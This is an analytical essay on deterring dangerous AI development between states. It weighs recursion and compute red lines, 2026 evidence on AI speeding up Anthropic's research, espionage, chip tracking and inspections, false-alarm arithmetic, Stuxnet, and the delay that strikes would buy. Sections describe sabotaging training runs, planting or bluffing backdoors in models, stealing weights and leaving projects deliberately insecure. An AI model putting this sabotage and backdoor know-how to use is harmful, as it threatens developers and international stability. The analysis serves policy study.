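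MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Both are easier to observe than research, and both take a long time, which gives other states more warning. But the same chips also run ordinary services, and MIRI accepts that its line would delay some of the benefits of AI. It says this line would mean forestalling advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM tries to deter only the last steps. The United States already has more data centers than any useful limit would allow, so a rival would have to demand that it give some up.

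Barnett and Scher mention precedents for dismantling data centers or chip plants: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed existing ships, and the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Dismantling these facilities would lengthen what Barnett and Scher call the breakout time, the time a country would need to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. For a threat to work, other states must be able to detect a breach and respond within that time.

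### Salami slicing and short warning times

The breakout time may be very short if the line is drawn at recursion. A company could use AI systems to write software autonomously, which is permitted, then switch the same systems, on the same chips, to designing their successors. MIRI argues that waiting until a rival has deployed AI capable of a recursion means reacting at the last possible moment. Monitoring would have to be extremely precise, and the response extremely fast. Barnett and Scher add that once AI systems capable of automating research exist, breakout times could be short even for a country with limited compute. States might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and it would be hard to verify that a rival had deleted a file.

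A rival can also approach the line in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI compares it with the pressure on Ukraine and Taiwan, where no single move clearly counts as the forbidden act. IAPS suggests that the United States could slowly add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs, so that China never saw a sudden jump that called for action. For example, a developer that made each month's run 10 percent larger than the last would use almost ten times as much compute per run after two years.

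Developers can cross a red line in small steps without intending to. According to MIRI, the help that AI gives to researchers will grow smoothly, so an honest developer and a cheating one could follow much the same path. A fixed number is harder to cross gradually than a limit defined by words like "autonomous", since a training run either exceeds 10²⁴ operations or doesn't. But with a fixed number, developers also know how far they can safely go.

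Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Abecassis the worry that a recursion could be over in days or weeks. They reply that rivals would have plenty of time, since most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. IAPS notes that very fast progress may catch a rival unprepared, but if progress is very slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage and there may be nothing to prevent. MAIM works best between these extremes. IAPS thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond, though an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms could still surprise it.

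Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence to be a useful red line, states could move to earlier lines with wider safety margins, using the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM recommends. This narrows their disagreement with MIRI considerably, leaving only the question of whether states could have those measures in place before they needed them.

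### Whether an ambiguous line can deter

Deterrence may not need the exact red line that critics ask for. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, and a precise line is only one way to do that. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threat. Laws also restrain people with vague words such as "reasonable". As a military example, IAPS says that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen.

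These comparisons are only partly reassuring. A blackout or a jet in foreign airspace can be observed, and the uncertainty is about how bad it must be to provoke a response. With a recursion, a government could be unsure what had happened as well as whether it crossed the threshold. A court can settle a dispute between two people over what was reasonable, but the United States and China would have no such judge. The power grid example is also weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave American power stations alone.

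Hendrycks and Khoja accept some vagueness about the red lines but expect continuing talks to make them clearer. If talks fail, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." IAPS similarly expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But a developer can receive this message only if it recognizes the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps an attacker hide. A developer that mistook sabotage for a software fault would fix the fault and carry on.

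If the line is ambiguous, a cautious government might also stop well short of it, but a frightened one might decide that an attack could come whatever it did and try to finish its project sooner.

### The recursion line in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the recursion line, because developers began to publish figures on how much of their research AI was doing. In September, Anthropic released an index of the work done by its model, Claude. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes AL3 as the level where AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4 as the level where it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

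Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. About 30,000 AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any time on the company's most-used internal platform. But no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

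OpenAI is heading in the same direction. It says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

If China had threatened to act when an American company began a recursion, as *Superintelligence Strategy* defines it, China would have had no reason to act on any date covered by Anthropic's figures, because people still supervised the work. A government that wanted more warning might have set a lower threshold, such as AI leading half of the research. Anthropic's two figures don't show when that would happen. The share would reach half between five and six months after August if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, but in about five weeks if it kept multiplying at the same rate.

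#### Measuring the pace of progress

A rival might care more about how fast the research goes than about who does it. The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at the company for eleven weeks with access to confidential data and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of a standard capability index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

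METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training fully autonomously. Progress had therefore become roughly twice as fast without a recursion. This is a problem for the recursion line, because if AI-assisted research can produce a large lead by itself, a state could gain much of what its rivals fear without crossing the line. METR (2026) had already criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports in May for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

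A red line based on training compute would have had a different weakness. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a foreign analyst who tracked only the size of training runs would have seen nothing unusual while the pace of progress nearly doubled.

Choosing a date is even harder if the line is a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two but said it was plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. A rival relying on the public version would have seen no breach, and even stealing the private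 version would not have settled whether the line had been crossed.

By November, METR's estimate of the speedup was close to two, but it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The same evidence could therefore support a claim that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

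The acceleration began in October 2025, more than a year before METR published its assessment. Acting then would have made little sense, since nobody could yet have recognized the trend, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to its early part. Much of the later evidence came from models Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had continued at its usual rate, apart from one jump.

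Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, but a written threshold and friendly access did not settle whether the company had crossed it. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment and thought the company seemed to have crossed it already. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would soon publish its own account of where it stood against the policy. A hostile government would have had to make the same judgment from outside and use it to decide whether to attack.

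The 2026 evidence favors Hendrycks and Khoja on one point. Progress sped up over many months, so a rival had time to notice, and nothing resembled a recursion that finishes in days. But such gradual acceleration also makes salami slicing possible, and no day in 2026 stood out as the day to act. Faster progress might give a clearer signal but leave less time to respond.

### Ways of monitoring a rival

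*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warns that it may be difficult to detect an extreme intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance. It says the public evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that benchmarks show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up the work of building the next one. To judge that, outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. A state that wants to know more than developers publish has several options, which work best for different red lines.

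#### Espionage

Spying is the most direct way to get such evidence without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to target AI developers' workplace messages, staff devices and buildings, where security is often lax. The messages would be especially useful for monitoring a recursion line. Anthropic compiled its automation index partly from internal Slack messages, so a foreign agency that obtained them could try to build a similar index.

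Those records would be harder to interpret than to obtain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees, in informal Slack polls, estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and because they described individual productivity rather than the speed of the whole company. A spy who stole the polls and took them literally would report a speedup six times METR's estimate.

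A government might also draw the wrong conclusion from good information. IAPS says that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they were wrong, China could see the decisive work without recognizing its importance.

#### Satellites and power use

Satellite images are better suited to checking a limit on chips or data centers than a limit on capabilities. Signs of heat or heavy power use can show that a large site is running, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. A company that switched its existing chips from AI-assisted research to autonomous AI research would not need to build anything new.

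Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellite imagery can easily reveal undeclared data centers. This is plausible for sites that draw as much power as a city, but optimistic for smaller ones in existing buildings. A cluster just over the 16 H100-equivalent limit in MIRI's draft treaty could fit in a single server rack, which satellites would not detect.

#### Chip tracking

Small clusters are easier to find if governments know who bought the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that sellers of advanced chips get a license for each sale, recording the buyer and any later transfer. Officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras. They would also verify that chips owners declared obsolete had been destroyed, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

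An AI chip could establish its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several known places. That is enough to show that it has left the country, but not which building it is in or what it is doing. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could also let it connect only to approved chips, or block training unless someone had authorized it. Hendrycks and colleagues present these measures as additions to ordinary enforcement and accept that they would not be perfectly secure.

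Their plan is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and smugglers, and it would need changes to work between great powers. An American licensing scheme can follow Nvidia's chips, but could cover Huawei's only if China cooperated. Barnett and Scher argue that if the major powers began tracking all AI chips now, a secret data center would be much less likely later. Chips that leave the factory before tracking begins are harder to account for.

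#### Inspections

Inspectors on the ground could look at the work directly. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory to check military activities. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI rivals could also agree on rights to monitor each other, and ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines before anyone builds them. A government would probably want something in return for letting inspectors in.

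METR's work at Anthropic, an unusually favorable case, gives some idea of what inspectors could achieve. The company had invited the evaluators, who interviewed its staff about fifteen times and studied its data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers disagreed about some of it. Foreign inspectors would face the same technical uncertainty, and their host might also be trying to deceive them. Their job would be easier if they only had to count chips.

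Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative because it feared the details could help other developers go faster. Such fears would be much stronger if the inspectors worked for a rival government. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest using AI systems as inspectors. Such a system would examine code and commands at the data center but could reveal only whether the facility was creating a forbidden model, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak what they saw.

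The idea's proponents call it speculative. Both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, although each would have a motive to tamper with it. They would also have to tell it what to look for, so they would still need to define the red line. The inspector's verdict would be hard to check without the underlying evidence. Readers of METR's published assessment have a similar problem, since they see its conclusions without most of the evidence, but the governments would be using the verdict to decide whether to launch a military strike.

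### Using threats to win transparency

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the prospect of an attack under MAIM gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals", so they need not rely on spying alone. A developer would have reason to accept inspectors who could show that its data center was only running consumer services.

MIRI objects that this reasoning is circular. A state needs good monitoring before it can credibly threaten to act when a rival crosses the line, so it can't use that threat to get the monitoring in the first place. The rival can refuse inspections and carry on, knowing that the other state can't tell whether it has done anything forbidden.

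According to MIRI, a state could instead tie its threat to something easy to see, such as a rival's refusal to allow inspections. If the rival refused, the state would attack AI projects not known to be dangerous, or targets unrelated to AI. MIRI calls this unprecedented and compares it to blackmail, which governments have reason to resist. It adds that states should scrutinize any transparency gained by coercion very carefully before trusting it. A government that opened its data centers under threat might well keep its most important work elsewhere.

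Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they expect fear of sabotage to bring about a gradual shift from spying to verification. The threat would not have to be precise at first, and better verification would then allow more exact red lines. IAPS agrees that the two countries would share an interest in verification once such a standoff existed, because without it each would be tempted to break out of the standoff first.

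This reply weakens the objection, since imperfect monitoring can support an imperfect threat. Current AI projects are large and badly secured, so their rivals already know something about them. But the process would be most dangerous at the beginning, when states relied on spies and guesswork to decide whether to carry out their threats. It could also stall if developers improved their security before governments agreed on inspections, leaving each side knowing less about the other than when they started. Drawing an early line at chips and data centers would avoid much of this difficulty, because states could monitor them reasonably well before anyone agreed to inspections.

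### How much an alarm should count

Imperfect monitoring produces false alarms, and simple arithmetic shows how much they matter. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has started a forbidden project. The government's monitoring system has an 80 percent chance of raising an alarm if the project exists and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. These numbers are invented but not especially pessimistic.

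Now imagine 1,000 such situations. In 50 of them the rival really has crossed the line, and the system raises an alarm in 40. In the other 950 the rival is innocent, but the system raises an alarm in 95. That makes 135 alarms, of which only 40 are genuine. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(breach | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

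An alarm from this fairly good system would therefore mean about a 30 percent chance of a real breach. The result depends much more on some of the numbers than on others:

| Chance of a breach before the alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a breach after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
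| 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching additional real breaches, which makes little difference. This is a good argument for inspections, which could show that a suspicious data center was doing ordinary work. The last row shows how much a government's prior suspicion matters. Even with no better monitoring, officials who already thought there was a 30 percent chance of cheating would find the same alarm fairly convincing.

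In the original example, a second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability that a breach had occurred from 30 to 77 percent. The second alarm would add little evidence if both sources had made the same mistake. A satellite analyst and a spy might both misread the same new building, for example, and governments have gone to war on mistaken intelligence before.

If there is a 30 percent chance that a suspected project is real, an attack certain to stop it would be worthwhile only if leaving a real project alone would be at least 2.4 times as bad as attacking an innocent one. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would say that this condition is easily met. But the same reasoning would also recommend an attack after much weaker alarms, and repeated checks would keep producing alarms. If the government checked an innocent rival once a month, and each check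 had an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 72 percent.

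## Covert sabotage and cyberattack

A government that is only 30 percent sure of a breach will hesitate to bomb a data center. It may be more willing to try the second and third rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, covert sabotage and overt cyberattack, which need not kill anyone and can begin on a small scale. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these rungs to make missile strikes unnecessary. For that to happen, sabotage would have to delay a developer long enough to change its decisions or its government's.

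### What sabotage would cost in time

In its analysis of how China might act against American AI projects, IAPS counts a campaign of attacks as successful only if it sets development back by at least six months.

An attacker could reach a project through its computer networks or through people with access to it, such as employees and contractors. A spoiled training run would probably be the easiest damage to undo. Since the developer can go back to a saved copy, the delay is roughly:

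delay = time until the developer notices the damage + time to find and remove the cause

If the developer notices a problem after two weeks and needs another week to find the cause, it loses three weeks. To delay the project by six months, the attacker would have to succeed nine times, against staff who grew warier after each attack.

Damaged hardware could take much longer to fix. If a site lost a tenth of its chips, it could continue with the rest, and a training run planned for 90 days would take 100. If it lost most of its chips, it might wait many months for replacements, because few factories can make them.

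Cutting power or cooling would stop the work immediately, but not for long unless equipment also broke. Power is easy to restore even after damage to electrical equipment, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, which covers a 2021 blackout at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The blackout probably did its lasting harm to the plant's centrifuges, which can shake themselves apart if they stop abruptly. Computer chips have no spinning rotors, so a similar blackout would probably do less lasting harm to a data center.

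An attacker could also make a developer distrust a model that works well. IAPS suggests that China could insert a backdoor, a hidden flaw that gives an outsider some influence over the model, or could simply claim to have inserted one. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for the sensitive military work that a decisive strategic advantage would depend on. This delay could last indefinitely, since it is very hard to prove that a large model contains nothing hidden. A bluff would take little effort, although a developer that had heard several false claims would start to ignore them. But the developer could still use the model for AI research, so a rival that mainly feared the developer losing control of its AI would gain little.

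IAPS's list of possible attacks also includes assassinating leading researchers. Killing them would destroy know-how that isn't stored in any backup, but few governments would consider a series of murders a mild response.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that attacked the Natanz plant. Centrifuges there spin uranium gas to concentrate the form that reactors and bombs need. Stuxnet interfered with the centrifuges' control equipment while hiding the problem from the operators. Security researchers identified it in June 2010. *The New York Times* reported in January 2011 that the United States and Israel had developed it together, according to Peace News' *US/Israel responsible for major cyber attack*.

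#### What its makers wanted

Analysts agree that Stuxnet's makers wanted to hold back Iran's enrichment program, but disagree about how much damage they intended. Van Dine, in a chapter for the Project on Nuclear Issues, describes the goal as "slowing or halting" enrichment. Ralph Langner, a German security expert who analyzed Stuxnet's code, concluded at the end of 2010 that its makers meant to delay enrichment by damaging centrifuges gradually.

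Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, were less certain. They wrote in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Stuxnet had failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge at the plant, but might have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number and stay hidden.

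An older version of Stuxnet supports the second reading. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this version was apparently active by late 2007 and could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. Langner (2013) thinks that nobody would have discovered it if its makers had not followed it with a cruder version, and that their priorities shifted during the operation. Anyone sabotaging an AI project would face the same choice between small amounts of damage, which can continue unnoticed for years, and an attack big enough to matter quickly, which is more likely to attract attention.

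#### How many centrifuges it destroyed

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have broken about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges. The estimate comes from the reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the machines but did not see them break. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades (groups of 164 centrifuges) in the plant's second module, A26, were enriching uranium. By November only six were. Those six idled cascades account for the whole drop of 984 working centrifuges reported in Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014). But most of those machines may not have broken, since the IAEA listed the idle cascades as under vacuum, and centrifuges under vacuum usually keep spinning.

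The worst came over the next few months. By early 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of A26's cascades, and around that time it removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. The figures 984 and about 1,000 therefore refer to different events, although accounts of Stuxnet often confuse the two.

MIRI cites Stuxnet to argue that sabotage has limited reach, writing that it "likely only affected 11%" of the centrifuges it could have affected. The IAEA data support 11 percent as a share of all the centrifuges at the plant, which had 8,692 at its peak, but don't show how many of those Stuxnet could have reached.

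| What happened | Centrifuges | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran replaced them in late 2009 or early 2010 | About 1,000 | All 8,692 installed at the peak | 11–12% |
| The same replacements, if all were in A26 | About 1,000 | The 2,952 in that module | 34% |
| Iran disconnected them by early 2010 | 1,804 | The 2,952 in that module | 61% |
| They stopped enriching between June and November 2009 | 984 | The 4,920 enriching in June | 20% |

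Albright and colleagues thought the first module, A24, might have escaped damage because it had different control equipment. If so, Stuxnet destroyed about a third of the machines it could reach. They also thought A24 might have suffered losses that Iran quickly repaired, which would put the true total above 1,000. In either case, MIRI is right that the attack was far from complete, but its 11 percent figure may understate Stuxnet's effect.

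Stuxnet may not have caused all of the losses, either. Iran's centrifuges were unreliable, and officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year. At that rate, the plant would have lost about 220 in three months without any attack. Albright and colleagues also considered whether A26 had badly made parts, though this would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. They could not confirm that Natanz had the equipment Stuxnet was designed to target, but settings in the program closely matched the speeds of Iran's centrifuges.

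Iranian officials had reason to minimize the damage. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of the country's nuclear agency said that his staff had caught the malware before it did any harm. Langner, by contrast, expected the next inspection to reveal far more than 984 damaged machines. But in February 2011, Albright's institute still put the loss at about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).

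#### How much time Iran lost

Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when A26 was having the most trouble, and stayed higher afterwards. Albright and colleagues suspected that the operators had repaired their working cascades first. They added that output was still far below the centrifuges' theoretical capacity, so Iran may have produced less uranium than it otherwise would have.

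The institute's early 2011 draft report, quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), found that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge program at Natanz in 2010 and helped slow its expansion. But Stuxnet "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of enriched uranium. Hundreds of new centrifuges had arrived to replace the broken ones, even though international sanctions banned Iran from buying nuclear equipment.

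Some evidence suggests a longer setback. In November 2010 the IAEA reported that enrichment at Natanz had stopped for a time, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. Meir Dagan, a former head of Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, credited covert measures with delaying Iran's nuclear program, but he was praising his own agency's work and meant the whole covert campaign, not just Stuxnet.

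The estimated delay therefore depends on whether one measures Iran's stockpile, which was hardly affected, or its plans for a bigger plant, which slipped by part of a year. An AI developer would probably suffer more from a delay in expansion, since a frontier model needs a very large cluster. But the developer could also protect its most important work, as the operators at Natanz seem to have done, for instance by moving chips from customer services to training.

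### Why sabotage might only slow a project down

MIRI expects AI developers to recover at least as well as Iran did. Developers follow a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they would probably notice interference long before the run ended. An attack on the hardware would have to work on different kinds of machines, often run by different operators. Staff who saw it spreading could switch off the power before it reached most of the machines. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a developer could move its training to another site.

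Each attempt would also make later attacks harder. Many cyberattacks exploit a flaw that the defender doesn't know about. Once the defender discovers it, the defender and other companies with the same flaw can make repairs. Langner and others published detailed analyses of Stuxnet, and Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) states that its only purpose is to help governments and plant owners protect themselves. Operators would have been better prepared for a second attack of the same kind.

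After a first attack, a developer would probably disconnect its most important systems from the internet, which would help but would not make them safe. Natanz's control systems had no internet connection, but a worker could have unknowingly carried Stuxnet inside. Langner lists relying heavily on such isolation as one of the mistakes people made after Stuxnet.

Research can also continue while the damaged systems are out of action, and better methods make up some of the lost time. At the lower estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or by a factor of about 1.7 (√3) over six months. If an attack delays the start of a four-month training run by six months, the improved methods shorten the run to 2.3 months, and the developer finishes 4.3 months late instead of six. The developer would recover less time if the attack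 also took away the chips its researchers needed for experiments.

Abecassis supports this argument with two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, but both kept developing AI, though more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development.

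This evidence is thin, and he himself calls it "a limited sample". He doesn't say how many games there were, and both exercises concern the same rivalry. The results also depend on how effective the designers or referees allow sabotage to be, which is itself disputed. Players risk nothing by continuing, whereas a real president might stop after losing a data center. The games are better evidence of behavior. People who know what is at stake seem to use covert sabotage readily, and their opponents don't necessarily treat it as the start of a war.

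If two countries slow each other down through sabotage, the leader may stay ahead. Suppose one needs 12 more months of work to reach superintelligence and the other needs 18. If sabotage wastes 20 percent of each side's time, the first finishes after 15 months and the second after 22.5, so the gap grows from 6 months to 7.5. Sabotage narrows a lead only if it slows the leader more. In this example, though, the delay would still give everyone three more months to negotiate or improve safety.

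### What favors the attacker

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are much easier to attack than this suggests, because lax security exposes the laboratories' information to well-resourced states, and fixing it would take time that developers need to stay competitive.

The threat of an attack could slow an AI project even if no attack came. A developer with a three-month lead would lose it by spending four months moving its work to a better-protected site. But much of that delay would occur only once, and the developer would then be harder to attack. The threat would be most effective early on, perhaps before any AI project was dangerous enough for a government to want to stop it.

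Ordinary failures also make sabotage harder to detect. Natanz's operators were used to replacing broken centrifuges, and AI developers are used to training runs that go wrong for no obvious reason. Investigating every odd result as possible sabotage would waste a great deal of time, but investigating none could let a real attack go unnoticed. Unlike the Iranians, AI developers can repeat a suspicious calculation on other machines and compare the answers, which should make repeated tampering harder to pass off as bad luck.

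Experience outside AI gives the skeptics some support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that there have been few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wars involving countries with leading cyber forces. They infer that even a capable state would struggle to severely damage a chosen target. One would expect governments to use their best cyberweapons in a war, which makes it less likely that they are just holding them back. On present evidence, an attacker could plausibly delay a developer by several weeks at a time, while a six-month delay would require a sustained campaign or the loss of a lot of hardware.

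### AI on both sides of an attack

AI systems that can find software flaws are useful to both attackers and defenders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a frontier project could use so many AI systems to fix its bugs that even a top-priority attack by a major state might fail. AI-assisted surveillance could also make it easier to catch an insider.

Using automated researchers to strengthen a developer's security was discussed as a possibility in 2025, but a developer with as many agents as Anthropic had by August 2026 could assign thousands of them to search its own code for weaknesses. A company with many automated researchers can still have poor security.

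Attackers have an advantage because they need only one opening, while a defender has to find and close them all. But the defender can study its own code freely and repair a flaw before anyone outside knows about it. Repairing a flaw often takes longer than finding it, partly because the developer may have to wait for an outside supplier to fix its equipment. The developer's AI agents also create a new risk, because they need access to code and computers to work. An intruder who gained control of some of them would have much the same access as a disloyal employee. For these reasons, a model's score at breaking into a test network is weak evidence of who would win a real contest, unless capable AI is also defending that network.

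MAIM is hard to enforce through sabotage because the country most likely to want it is the one that has fallen behind, and its AI will usually be weaker than the AI defending its target. Anyone can use the models that companies release, but a leading developer can defend itself with models it has kept private, as Anthropic's unreleased models show. If a recursion widened the gap, cyberattacks would become harder just as the rival grew more desperate to stop the project. A rival that foresaw this might attack earlier, when it had weaker evidence of danger.

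Wildeford and Delaney think breakthroughs in either attack or defense could change the balance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if defense wins, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A state with a modest cyber force might run out of options milder than missiles while the United States and China still had several.

### Leaving projects open to attack

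One way to avoid that outcome is to keep AI projects deliberately less secure than they could be. IAPS advises people who would prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence not to pursue level 5 security, the top of RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Level 5 is meant to withstand the world's most capable states. Rivals could more easily watch a project below that level, which should reduce false alarms, and more easily damage it by cyberattack, which would make them less likely to turn to missiles.

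A commenter defending MAIM in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney wanted states to preserve their mutual vulnerability as technology changes, for example by agreeing to keep their computing power centralized. Wildeford and Delaney also mention intentional vulnerability as a possible step toward a stable standoff, but they describe an opposite strategy too, in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack.

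Each government would accept such weakness only if its rival did the same, and the rival's compliance would be hard to check. A state can't easily prove that its defenses have gaps without revealing where they are, and it could close the gaps the next day. It could also leave one project exposed and do its real work elsewhere. Private companies would object too, since the same weaknesses would put their trade secrets at risk.

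The greatest drawback of leaving AI projects open to sabotage is the risk of theft. Access that lets a foreign agency damage a model may also let it copy the weights, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a current American model if it wanted to. Security below level 5 could still keep out most criminals and terrorists, but the gap between them and governments would narrow if AI gave small groups skills that only governments have now. It would then be much harder to meet Barnett and Scher's requirement that defenses stop terrorists while letting rival states through.

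Theft might remove the reason for sabotage. The commenter argued that stealing weights is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between two countries. IAPS notes that if the country behind could keep stealing models well into a recursion, the leader might never gain a decisive advantage, and nobody would need to attack. However, a country with fewer chips would still get less use out of a stolen model. Theft also would not slow AI development, as successful sabotage would. And if its builders could not reliably control the model, a second government would now be running it too.

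## Military strikes and the delay they would buy

If hackers and insiders can delay a developer by only a few weeks at a time, a government that wants a longer delay may turn to kinetic strikes, the fourth rung of MAIM's escalation ladder. These use missiles, drones or bombs to destroy the developer's buildings and chips. How long a strike would hold a country back depends on how much it destroys, how fast new chips arrive, how the country uses the chips it has left, and how much its algorithms improve in the meantime.

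### Lost chips and lost deliveries

Suppose a country has 100 units of chips and its stock doubles every year, so that it would normally reach 200 after one year. A strike destroys 90 units. If the factories keep delivering as planned, the stock *t* years later is:

stock = 10 + 100 × (2^t − 1)

This reaches 200 when 2^t = 2.9, or after about 1.54 years. The strike therefore delays the country by a little over six months. Destroying 50 units would have delayed it by about four months, and destroying every chip in the country by about seven. At this rate of growth, three quarters of the chips the country will own in two years don't exist yet, so an attack on today's data centers can't destroy them.

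Now suppose the attacker also damages the chip factories, so that deliveries fall to a tenth of the plan. The stock then grows as 10 × 2^t and takes 4.3 years to reach 200, which is 3.3 years late. The comparison changes with the number of chips the country needs:

| Chips needed | Strike destroys 90 chips | Deliveries fall to a tenth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 months | 10 months | 3.3 years |
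| 200 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 800 | 2 months | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |

Destroying the present stock of chips barely delays a country that needs 800 units, because nearly all of them will come from future deliveries. Damaging the factories does little to delay a country that needs 110, because it already has most of them. Attacking both the stock and the factories leaves the country with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have had on any given date, so the delay is the same in every row.

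These figures assume that deliveries never return to the original plan. If they returned to it after two years, the combined attack would delay the country's 200th unit by about 18 months instead of 3.3 years. Deliveries could also fall without any damage to factories. If a strike on data centers alone frightened investors and insurers enough to halve deliveries, the delay would be about 15 months.

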